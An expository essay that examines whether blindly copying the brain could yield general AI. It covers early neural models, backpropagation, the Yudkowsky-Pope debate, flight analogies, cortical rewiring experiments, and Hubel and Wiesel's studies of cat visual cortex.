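# Copying the brain as a route to general AI, and what image recognition shows

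## What it means to copy a brain, and what would count as evidence

General AI usually means a machine that can handle many kinds of intellectual task. One proposed way to build it is to copy something that already does so. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of what brain research could offer AI, describes humans as the only known agents capable of general intelligence. *AI-GAs* (2019), a paper on competing routes to general AI, uses "mimic path" for the plan in which neuroscientists reverse-engineer animal brains and rebuild them computationally. In a bolder version of the plan, researchers would skip the reverse-engineering, copy the brain first, and learn later, if ever, why the copy works. Its supporters point to image recognition, where networks modelled loosely on the brain's visual areas came to lead the field.

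### Neurons, synapses and the cortex

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Its branches, called dendrites, pick up chemicals that neighbouring neurons release, and these make the cell more or less likely to fire. When it fires, a short electrical pulse travels down a long fibre called the axon and causes the far end to release chemicals. The junction between one neuron and the next is called a synapse. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, and the visual cortex is the part of it that processes signals from the eyes.

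Real neurons are more complicated than this simple account. A maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs whose only function is to signal that the body has stretched. It fires faster the further the body stretches, so its rate carries information that a plain on-or-off signal would lose. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread across whole regions and change how circuits behave over seconds or minutes. Nobody has built a machine that includes all of this, so every "copy" of a brain so far has left something out, whether deliberately or not.

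### The artificial unit

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) made the first influential decision of that kind, and it was drastic. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* assumes that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment, that a single active inhibitory synapse blocks it completely, and that the wiring never changes. McCulloch and Pitts could build a net of such neurons for a very wide class of logical expressions. One of their nets reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only an instant, and feels cold if it stays. They knew that learning alters real nervous systems, and they wrote that neither of them took the formal equivalence to be "a factual explanation". Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine that the framework was "complete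 rubbish" as a picture of how nervous systems are wired.

Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, added learning. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine" in which a grid of sensors stands in for the retina and feeds a set of association units. Each unit adds up its excitatory and inhibitory inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Active units gain "value", which makes their later signals count for more. Rosenblatt deliberately left out much of the biology, partly because so much of it was unknown.

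The unit in today's networks is a close relative. It multiplies each input by a number, the weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function (one whose graph is not a straight line). With two inputs:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.5, the total is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1. A common choice for f is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and here gives 0.73. The weights correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses, with negative weights for inhibitory ones, and the output to how strongly the neuron fires. Without a nonlinear f, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would gain nothing.

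Artificial neurons correspond only loosely to biological ones. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern network needs between five and eight layers of artificial neurons to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

### Training, backpropagation and inductive bias

Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers. Suppose the right answer in the example was 1. The unit gave 0.73, so the error is about 0.036 by a standard measure, half the square of the gap. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight and the bias. The slope is −0.053 for both the first weight and the bias, and −0.026 for the second weight, whose input was half as large. Subtracting each slope from the corresponding weight or bias makes the weights 2.05 and −2.97 and the bias 0.55, which raises the output to 0.75. Training repeats this step many times, over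 many examples.

This is easy with one unit. It is harder with several layers, because the training examples don't give correct outputs for the "hidden" units in the middle. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes how backpropagation solves this problem in two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes its output layer by layer. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and works back towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate the slope for every weight. One of the paper's networks learned to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, it had learned a solution that nobody had designed and that used just two hidden units.

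This procedure came from the brain only in a weak sense. The idea that learning changes the strength of connections does come from the study of brains. The psychologist Donald Hebb put it forward in 1949, and Rosenblatt built on it. But the rule for which connection to change, and by how much, comes from calculus. *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (2023), a survey, attributes the procedure to the way the brain modifies the connections between neurons, but Rumelhart and colleagues themselves wrote that the procedure, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Their objection has held up. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, gives the reasons: the error would have to travel backwards through exactly the same connection strengths as the forward signal, while synapses generally run one way, and the error at each layer depends on the output of the entire network.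 The brain's own learning rule is still unknown. Etter nevertheless ranks the procedure as the state of the art for training.

Examples alone do not determine what a network learns, because countless rules fit any finite set of them. A learner also needs an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that makes some solutions easier to find. (This is unrelated to the bias in the formula above.) The wiring of Rosenblatt's machine is an example. In the fuller version, each unit in the first layer takes its inputs mostly from one neighbourhood of the retina, which helps to detect contours. Rosenblatt thought physiology supported this arrangement. In the simplified version, the inputs come from random points all over the retina, and the machine groups shapes by how much area they share, whatever their outlines. Both versions use the same kind of units, but the wiring changes which shapes the machine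 treats as similar. Convolutional networks, which later led image recognition, rest on a stronger assumption of this kind.

Much of the appeal of copying the brain's structure is that it limits which designs need to be considered. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) presents the vast space of possible designs as an obstacle to general AI, and resemblance to the brain as a way to narrow that space. Researchers who copy the brain's wiring may copy useful assumptions built into it, without being able to say what those assumptions are.

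### Structure, activity and behaviour

A builder can copy a brain's structure, its activity or the behaviour it produces, and all three appear in the proposals that Mineault and colleagues review. Structure is the wiring and architecture, ranging from a complete map of a nervous system's connections (a connectome) to the rough idea that vision passes through a series of layers. Activity is what neurons do, as recorded while an animal looks at pictures or moves about. Behaviour is what people say and do.

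Some of the materials are harder to get than others. To map every synapse, researchers must fix, slice and image a dead brain, but they can record activity only from a living one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that no method had yet recorded single electrical pulses from more than 90 per cent of any organism's neurons at once. They also found that datasets with both structure and activity from the same individual were exceptionally rare, so researchers with a wiring diagram usually have no record of activity in that brain. Records of behaviour are far more plentiful, and they include the human writing on which language models train.

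Behaviour also has a weakness as evidence, which Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. This is a serious problem for recreating the diarist, but less obviously one for building a capable machine, since competence at many tasks might not depend on any one person's memories. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without the wings, feathers and muscles of birds.

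### Two degrees of fidelity

Brain-inspired design borrows selected ideas from the brain and fills in the rest by engineering. The essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* uses the term to mean copying or reinventing the brain's high-level data structures and algorithms, and explicitly excludes low-level details such as neurons that fire in pulses.

Brain emulation requires much more. The simulation must be detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues also require the model to produce its outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise requires that the model "behaves for the same reasons a real brain does", and estimates that a human emulation is likely a few decades away. The threshold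 for a "whole" brain is somewhat arbitrary. Zanichelli and colleagues set it at 90 per cent of the neurons, and the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* sets it at 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between asking what problem a brain solves, what algorithm it uses to solve it, and how its cells carry out that algorithm. Brain-inspired design mostly borrows answers to the first two questions, so someone must first have found those answers or guessed them well. Emulation starts from the cells, and could in principle go ahead without anyone knowing either answer.

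### What "blind" means

Copying is blind to the extent that the copyist does not know which of the copied features matter, even if they understand how those features work. A biologist might know precisely how a channel in a cell membrane opens and closes without knowing whether a machine would lose anything by leaving it out.

The work of McCulloch and Pitts is a good example of the opposite condition. By 1943, experiments had not shown whether inhibition blocks a neuron outright or only raises its threshold. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that it blocks the neuron, then proved that any net built on one assumption has an equivalent built on the other, though perhaps with different timing. They therefore knew that, for their purposes, they could ignore this detail.

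Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological details a faithful brain emulation needs is "a central, unresolved question". Their candidates include neuromodulators, particular proteins and the glial cells that surround neurons. Mineault and colleagues are similarly unsure which details of the brain matter for the properties that would make AI safer, and conclude that it would be risky to bet on a single level of description. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* describes AI that takes most of its functionality from the human brain, and whose creators need not understand the brain more than they must to simulate it.

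Copying can be more or less blind. Someone who copies a whole wiring diagram because any part might be important is copying almost blindly, but someone who copies one feature to test a theory about it is not, even if the theory turns out to be wrong.

### Four questions for any case

Every model leaves out so much of the brain that saying it copies "the brain" is never enough. Anyone who makes this claim has to name the feature that was copied and say whether it belongs to structure, activity or behaviour.

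A system was built blindly if its builders didn't understand why it would work when they built it. Finding an explanation later doesn't change that, and a vague hunch about the cortex doesn't count as understanding.

Training rules, data and faster chips can all improve a brain-like system, so its success alone doesn't show that the features copied from the brain matter. According to Quanta Magazine, networks had reached only three layers in the 1990s and grew to dozens and then hundreds in the 2010s, once computer scientists had learned to run many calculations at the same time on smaller chips. The best evidence that a copied feature matters is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces that feature and measures how much worse the system performs.

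The claim under test is about general capabilities, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including tasks the system was not built for. *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* gives reasoning, problem-solving and creativity as examples. A network that labels photographs better than any person has only one skill. Such success could show that copying the brain is useful, but general AI would still be a long step away.

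Rosenblatt's perceptron copied only some features of the brain, including the threshold unit and the connection that changes with use. He had some understanding of what he was copying, since he chose those features based on a theory of how brains store information and derived equations for how many units a given stimulus would activate. But he had to supply the exact rules for changing values himself, and he compared three versions of them. The machine that the US Navy unveiled in 1958 could read a row of holes punched in a card and predict whether the next one would appear on the left or the right.

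## The argument that copying could work without understanding

Rosenblatt started from a theory of memory and built a machine to fit it. A bolder plan is to copy the brain first and explain it later. One version of this plan is called "imitationalism". Its supporters accept that understanding comes first for narrow skills such as calculation, symbolic logic or the game of Go. They think general intelligence is different because the principles behind the human brain are among the hardest things anyone has tried to work out, and it seems unwise to wait for them. They would instead build a "neurocomputer", a machine whose electronic parts behave like neurons and synapses, give it sensors and a physical body, and train it until it became intelligent. They say that for thousands of years engineers have built things before understanding them, and they count the first aeroplane among the successes.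 Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) argue in *Brain-like Machine* that neural networks now run as programs on ordinary computers because electronic neurons and synapses are lacking.

Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it has general intelligence.
2. Researchers can measure the structure responsible for that intelligence and rebuild it in another material.
3. A close enough copy has the same abilities, whether or not its builders know why.
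4. Researchers can get that close.

### How close is close enough

Few people in this debate deny that the brain is a physical system. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the idea that intelligence is beyond science to vitalism, the old belief that living things contain something more than ordinary matter. Vitalists could not yet explain how life worked and wrongly concluded that nobody ever would.

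Still, this premise helps a copyist less than it seems to, because a human brain gets most of its abilities from years of living in a body among other people. A copy of a newborn's brain would need an upbringing, and a copy of an adult's brain would have to include all the changes that upbringing had made. The neurocomputer's supporters prefer to train their machine themselves, so it has sensors and a body.

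The second premise is hard to apply because a blind copyist doesn't know which features are "responsible", so they must either measure everything that might matter or guess. Measuring everything is out of reach for now. Zanichelli and colleagues found that researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same brain. Guessing is easy, but a guess about what matters is already a small theory of how the brain works.

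The third premise is the strongest, at least in its extreme form. If a copy reproduces every cause of the brain's behaviour, it will behave the same way, and the builder's understanding is not one of those causes. A person can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read. The difficulty is knowing how much the copy can differ from the brain before this stops being true. *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, gives the pessimistic answer with an example from computing. Two deterministic computations with the same data and rules must give the same output, but if a single bit of input changes, the outputs may have nothing in common.

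Brains can tolerate some variation. No two people have the same wiring, and people lose neurons throughout their lives and go on thinking. So for any working brain, there must be a range of slightly different brains that would also work. But the variation among healthy people shows only some of the ways a brain can safely differ. A simulation might get every connection right and still use the wrong rule for how connections change with experience. Every synapse would then share the same error, and healthy people may never differ in that way.

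This is why the third and fourth premises are hard to accept together. A copy that matched a brain molecule by molecule would almost certainly have the same abilities, but nobody has any idea how to make one. Anyone with a laptop can make a loose copy, consisting of many simple units with adjustable connections, but its resemblance to a brain gives hardly any reason to expect intelligence from it. Proposals for general AI fall somewhere in between, and their defenders may be tempted to argue as if a copy could be as sure to work as the exact one and as easy to build as the loose one. The networks that came to lead image recognition were loose copies, so the argument about exact copies doesn't explain why they worked.

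Someone who copies a brain without understanding it also has a problem when the copy fails, because they have no theory they can use to find the faulty part. In the discussion below *Failure By Analogy*, one participant agreed that a project to copy human minds would eventually succeed if its engineers were willing to run flawed copies and debug them, though they would have to throw ethics "out the window". The open question was whether this would happen before somebody built AI by understanding it.

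Another participant was more hopeful, because simulations of the retina and of parts of the auditory cortex had already produced the expected results. This is fair evidence for simulation, but weaker evidence that copying could work without understanding, because the same participant said that researchers understand how the neurons in those areas process information, so the modellers knew what results to expect. A participant also asked whether anyone had ever reproduced a useful function of a neural circuit by studying its cells in fine detail, with no idea of what the circuit does at a higher level, and doubted that anyone had. Work on simulated worms and flies has since tested that doubt.

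### One shared feature

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, said his objection was to loose copies. In the mistake he describes, someone builds X and expects it to do P because it resembles Y, which does P. An alchemist makes this mistake if he coats lead in lemon glaze and expects gold because both are yellow. So would someone who expected a circuit board to add because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus.

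He thought the usual case for neural networks was no better. In his view, a network trained by backpropagation resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. Earthworms have neurons too, so artificial neurons are no reason to expect a network to turn out like a person rather than a worm. Neurons may not even be the important part. Evolution had no transistors to work with, and the brain may owe its abilities far more to the long selection that shaped its design than to its material.

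He proposed testing people by asking them to defend their machine without mentioning the brain. Someone might claim, for instance, that 10¹⁷ operations a second are enough for human-level intelligence. If they got the number by counting signals between neurons, they couldn't defend it without mentioning the brain. The Wright brothers, by contrast, could have explained to someone who had never seen a bird that a moving wing pushes air downwards and so holds the machine up.

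Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) makes a related case through a parable about people who add by instinct and don't know how they do it. Their calculators store long tables of sums that experts have typed in, and return an error for anything outside the table. People propose different ways to improve the calculators. Some want to enter more facts, or to have the machine learn from sets of apples or read the Web. Others want to imitate evolution, or wait for computers as powerful as the brain. One person wants to scan every neuron in a human brain and simulate the circuits that add. Another says there's no need to wait for the scan, because neural networks are just like the brain and can learn arithmetic without anybody understanding how.

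The reader, who learned to add in school, can see the small thing all these people are missing, which is that a processor adds large numbers by treating each one as an ordered row of digits. Yudkowsky objects that the plans are ways to avoid facing one's own confusion, and that ignorance also hides the reasons a plan will fail.

The parable assumes that intelligence, like addition, has a simple underlying principle. It also mocks a plan that could work, since simulating the circuits that add in a human brain would produce a machine that adds if the scan were good enough. Yudkowsky accepted the same point about intelligence. *Failure By Analogy* allows that when two processes are nearly identical inside, one can almost prove things about one from the other. Elsewhere he made an exception for a network as similar to human brains as those brains are to each other, and he granted that a mechanical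 duplicate of the brain would work, as would evolving an AI by natural selection. He therefore accepted strict copying in principle but rejected confidence based on a partial likeness.

### Pope's reply and the dispute over it

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope used Yudkowsky's voodoo-doll argument against him. He counted Yudkowsky among the sceptics who doubted deep learning for theoretical reasons and turned out to be wrong. Classical learning theory had led people to expect that a network with far more adjustable weights than it seemed to need would memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. But very large networks did well on new examples, and theorists revised their assumptions only afterwards.

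Pope thinks it worked because powerful thinking comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. On this view, evolution gave people a general way of learning and tilted it towards what their ancestors needed, and the main difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates is probably size. He compares this with the transformer, a network design that researchers first made for language. With almost no changes, it also learned to recognise images, process audio and navigate games. If Pope is right, the brain and the artificial network share something important, and people had good reason to take hope from the likeness.

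Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Pope had misread him. They said he had argued that a likeness to the brain doesn't justify confidence in neural networks, not that the networks will fail. They added that large language models work because an enormous supply of text was available and predicting it well requires competence in many subjects, not because the models resemble brains. The same network trained only on chess would play chess and do little else. Design mattered too, since someone who planned only to make a network wider would not have produced a capable language model.

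The defence is logically sound, but it is too generous a reading of what Yudkowsky wrote. *Artificial Addition* contains the sentence "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." This predicts that people who build without understanding will fail, and it has not held up well. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of his own book, reports that the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, have acknowledged how poorly their field understands current systems. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a reason for alarm, and it may well be one, but it is also evidence that people can build working systems they understand poorly.

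*The world where LLMs are possible*, a post from July 2023, tries to identify where the parable went wrong. Three of the plans that Yudkowsky ridiculed (store enough facts, learn the relations between them, get the knowledge from the Web) describe fairly well how language models came about. The post argues that language is not part of arithmetic, so learning it is a needlessly roundabout way to build a machine that only has to add. But language and the ability to generalise from examples are both parts of intelligence, so learning them is a sensible way to work towards it. The parable would have fitted if intelligence came from one simple principle, as Yudkowsky probably believed. The post does not say that this belief has been refuted.

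This is not enough to support the copying argument as a whole. The builders of language models knew a good deal about how to train a network and what to train it on, but they did not know what the trained network computes. Their success is evidence against the rule that one must understand an intelligent machine before building it, but it does not show how much the machine's resemblance to a brain contributed.

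### What the aeroplane copied

Flight is the favourite example on both sides. The imitationalists cite the first aeroplane as a triumph of imitation. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that the Wright brothers had calculated that their machine would fly and had not relied on its likeness to a bird. He wrote that an aeroplane "would fly just as high" if birds had never existed, but admitted that he was only "fairly confident" about what the calculations contained.

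His critics reply that he has the most important part of the history wrong. When the Wrights began, gliders already flew and engines were getting lighter and stronger every year, but the problem of control was unsolved. Some designers relied on a rudder, as on a ship, which worked poorly. Wilbur Wright had watched buzzards and thought they recovered their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers built wings that the pilot could twist in the same way, a method called wing warping, which was later at the centre of the patent disputes. They also relied heavily on experiment, and tested many wing shapes in a wind tunnel they had built.

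Many years later, Orville Wright complicated this account by comparing learning the secret of flight from birds to learning a magician's trick, which is easy to see once you know what to look for. So the birds may have confirmed an idea as much as they supplied one. Either way, the Wrights already knew which problem they wanted to solve, and they took from birds one mechanism that addressed it, ignoring the feathers and the flapping. That is much closer to brain-inspired design than to blind imitation. The inventors who came nearest to blind imitation built machines with flapping wings, which failed to fly.

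The hot-air balloon is a better example of success without understanding. The Montgolfier brothers had seen fabric float upwards over a fire, and they thought the smoke was lifting it. Their balloon flew even though this theory was wrong. They had seen many things float, and they could build a balloon and try again. But their case supports trial and error more than imitation, because they weren't copying an animal.

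Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, draws a different lesson from flight. He imagines an argument in the late 1800s between Shorty and Longs. Shorty thinks flying machines will arrive soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, that air passing through the feathers might matter, and that evolution needed a huge number of generations to produce a bird. In a parallel argument about AI, Shorty expects human-level machines soon after engineers can train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. Longs lists the ways brains differ from artificial networks.

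To see who was right about flight, Kokotajlo and his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on the power-to-weight ratios of old engines. The ratio rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engine power determined the decade. Even without the Wrights, someone would eventually have had engines powerful enough to fly a crude design.

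More power increases the number of designs that work, which makes one easier to find, but a bad design still fails. He says himself that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger. He expects more computing power to make working designs easier to find in the same way.

His other argument concerns the complexity of the brain. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for transformative AI. Evolution would still have produced the intricate brain that people have, because a brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and could hardly pass through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would also give predators many more chances to kill the child. Evolution would therefore have favoured clever shortcuts that an engineer with a large data centre might not need. A sceptic who names something the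 brain does that machines don't must also show that AI needs it, and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

Kokotajlo rightly calls the evidence from flight weak. It comes from one invention, the engine data have gaps, and he would like somebody to study other attempts to build something that nature had already made. His argument also supports copying the brain less than it may appear to, because it allows size and training to make up for a lack of close resemblance. If he is right, the brain is mainly useful for showing that general intelligence is possible and suggesting roughly how much machinery it takes.

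### Copying the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, takes a position between copying everything and starting afresh. He wrote *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, whose title states most of his thesis. He starts from ordinary machine learning, where the program that trains a network can be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon, but the trained network may contain billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Anyone who understands the program can make such a network without having to explain the weights.

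Byrnes thinks the brain is similar. To explain a human brain completely, scientists would have to account for everything its owner has learned and all the chemistry by which its cells carry out the learning. To build a machine that thinks like a brain, they would need the learning algorithms and their rough layout, and the machine would learn the rest from experience. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he estimates that 96 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that it produces nothing useful until it has learned something. That part includes the cortex and the cerebellum, at the back of the head. The remainder, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, holds inherited reflexes and drives such as hunger.

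Byrnes's plan requires far more understanding than imitationalism does. The neurocomputer's builders would reproduce the components and hope that doing so also reproduced the right algorithm. Byrnes wants researchers to understand the algorithm well enough to write it themselves, but accepts that they may know nothing about what it will later learn. This makes the task much smaller, but nobody has finished the rest. To leave out the chemistry, an engineer must also know which parts of it are only the brain's way of running the algorithm.

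The effort saved also depends on how many algorithms the cortex uses. If there is only one, whoever works it out for vision has most of what they need for hearing, movement and planning, but if every region has its own, success in vision reveals little about how the others work.

### Does the whole cortex learn in the same way?

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle gave the best-known argument for a common method. In the 1950s he found that neurons in the touch area of a cat's cortex are arranged in narrow vertical columns, and that the cells in a column respond to the same kind of stimulus. In his 1978 essay *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function*, he proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. Under a microscope, the areas for sight, touch and movement look much alike, with similar types of cells and arrangements of layers. Mountcastle inferred that they perform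 the same basic operation. If so, an area is visual only because it receives signals from the eyes.

One way to test this is to send signals from the eyes to a different part of the brain. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this with ferrets, which suit the experiment because they are born while the fibres from their eyes are still growing towards their targets. In newborn ferrets, the researchers destroyed some of the tissue where those fibres normally end. They also cut off sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. The optic fibres grew into the auditory thalamus, and the auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes.

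Sur, Garraghty and Roe reported in 1988 that cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to light, and that some responded best to particular orientations or directions of movement, as cells in the visual cortex do. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found in 2000 that cells with similar preferred orientations were grouped together, as they are in normal visual cortex.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) then asked whether the animals could use this cortex to see. They rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one place for a reward after a sound and to another after a light, showing the light only in the part of the visual field covered by the normal side. They then showed the light in a part that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets generally went to the place for lights. If activity in the auditory cortex always registered as sound, they should have gone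 to the place for sounds. They could also tell striped patterns apart, though they needed coarser stripes than normal ferrets do.

These remarkable results show that input decides much of what a patch of young cortex becomes, but enthusiasts sometimes draw conclusions from them that they don't support. The rewired area was an imperfect copy of visual cortex. Its groups of cells were less orderly than normal, vision was less sharp, and it kept some of the wiring typical of auditory cortex. Sight and hearing are also rather similar tasks for a brain, since in both a sense organ sends an ordered map of signals through the thalamus. Nobody has shown by rewiring that a piece of auditory cortex could take over planning. The experiments also did not identify any learning rule, so the claim that both areas use the same one is an inference from how similar the results look.

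Evidence from humans extends this point a little. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes them misread the letters. Their visual cortex helps with a task that uses touch and involves language, without surgery to rewire the brain.

Jacob Cannell built a general theory on findings like these. His 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, to which Pope refers his readers, argues that nearly all important mental abilities are learned. In his view, people inherit the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout, and a small set of simple built-in circuits. He contrasts this with the view that evolution has fitted the brain with many specialised modules, each with its own inherited program. If he is right, the step from vision to general intelligence is fairly short, because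 vision comes from applying a general learning system to input from the eyes.

### What the brain inherits

The cortex is less uniform than Mountcastle's summary suggests. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided it into dozens of areas by how their cells looked, and scientists still use his numbers. The layer that receives most of the input from the thalamus is thick in the primary visual cortex and hard to make out in the motor cortex. In primates, the primary visual cortex also has far more neurons under each square millimetre of surface than most other areas.

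Some of these differences appear before experience could have caused them. Miyashita-Lin and colleagues (1999) studied mutant mice in which fibres from the thalamus never reached the cortex. The usual boundaries in gene activity still appeared at birth, which suggests that incoming signals alone do not make the areas different. The same is true at a coarser scale in people, most of whom process language mainly in the left half of the brain.

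A supporter of a single method can accept all of this, because one learning rule could run everywhere with different settings, as engineers use the same training procedure for networks of different shapes. Byrnes takes roughly this view. But a copyist would then have to get the settings right too, and nobody has a list of them. The cortex also holds only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, while the cerebellum, which has a very different circuit, holds about 69 billion.

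Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks the emphasis on learning is a mistake. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he points out that animals can do a lot with almost no practice. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Animals don't have time to learn such things from scratch, so he concludes that most of what they do relies on wiring specified by their genes. Learning builds on this wiring, and is fast because so much is already in place. He considers it misleading to compare training a network to a child growing up, because training also has to produce what the child inherits from evolution.

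The genome can't list every connection, though. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of targets for 100 trillion connections would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has roughly three billion letters at two bits each, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. That is too small by a factor of about 600,000. Zador calls this the "genomic bottleneck". Genes must instead hold compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell should connect to which, and he suggests that AI researchers should look for these rules.

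The bottleneck also gives Cannell's side some support. The inherited part of the brain's design has to fit into 750 megabytes along with the instructions for the rest of the body. In a discussion that Pope quotes, Yudkowsky put evolution's contribution to the human brain at 7.5 megabytes, a hundredth of the genome. Both camps therefore agree that the inherited design is tiny compared with the finished brain, but they disagree about what it contains and whether a machine could do without it.

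Kokotajlo's argument suggests that a copy might not need much of the brain's inherited structure. Some of that structure may only make up for a small skull and a short childhood, and larger networks and more data could replace it. Some may exist to make animals want food and offspring, which has little to do with how capable they are, and an engineer may not want it. Zador's argument suggests that other parts let animals learn from so few examples, so leaving them out would be a serious loss. It would be hard to tell from an adult brain which parts a copy needs, because a map of its connections doesn't show which ones came from the genes and which from experience.

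## From the cat's visual cortex to the first convolutional networks

The engineers who built the first convolutional networks avoided much of this difficulty by copying only a few ideas about the visual cortex. Most of these ideas go back to experiments on cats that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began at Johns Hopkins University in the late 1950s.

### Recording from single cells

Signals from the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, pass through a relay in the thalamus on their way to the visual cortex. The physiologist Stephen Kuffler had already studied the cells that send these signals by shining small spots of light on a cat's retina. He found that each cell had a receptive field, a patch of the retina where light changed how fast the cell fired. The fields were round. In some cells, light in the centre raised the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowered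 it, and in others the effects were reversed.

Hubel and Wiesel tried Kuffler's spots on cells in the cortex, which at first stayed silent. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they found a stimulus that worked by accident in 1958, after several hours of recording from one cell. They were monitoring the cell through a loudspeaker, and as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument, it "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a faint, straight shadow on the retina, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle rather than to the dot.

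Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, described experiments on 24 cats. The cats were lightly anaesthetised, and a drug kept their eyes still. The researchers lowered a fine tungsten wire into the cortex until it picked up the pulses of a single cell, then moved spots and slits of light around to find what changed the cell's firing. They recorded from several hundred cells but based their findings on 45, each studied for two to nine hours.

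One of these cells fired weakly when a round spot, one degree across, fell on the centre of its receptive field. A spot eight degrees across, which covered the entire field, produced no response. A vertical slit one degree wide and eight degrees long made the cell fire strongly, but the same slit had no effect when it was horizontal.

Hubel and Wiesel explained this by the layout of the cell's receptive field. Light in a narrow vertical strip excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit filled the excitatory strip and missed the inhibitory areas. A horizontal slit covered a small part of the strip and larger parts of the inhibitory areas, so the effects cancelled out. The large spot failed to excite the cell for the same reason.

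### Simple and complex cells

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported on 303 cells from 40 cats and classified 233 of them as "simple". They could map a simple cell's receptive field with small spots and use the map to predict how the cell would respond to other shapes. Turning a slit by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

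The other 70 cells were "complex", and maps made with small spots did not explain their behaviour. One of them did not respond to round spots of any size, but it responded to a thin slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across, as long as the slit was horizontal.

Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives its input from a group of simple cells. These simple cells all respond to the same orientation, but the field of each covers a slightly different place. An edge with that orientation anywhere in the area will excite at least one of them, which will then excite the complex cell.

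They also suggested a purpose for this arrangement. An animal needs to recognise a shape wherever it falls on the retina, and it would be wasteful to have thousands of cells for each shape, one for every possible position. A cell at a still higher level, with input from several complex cells, could respond to a whole shape even if the shape's position or size changed somewhat.

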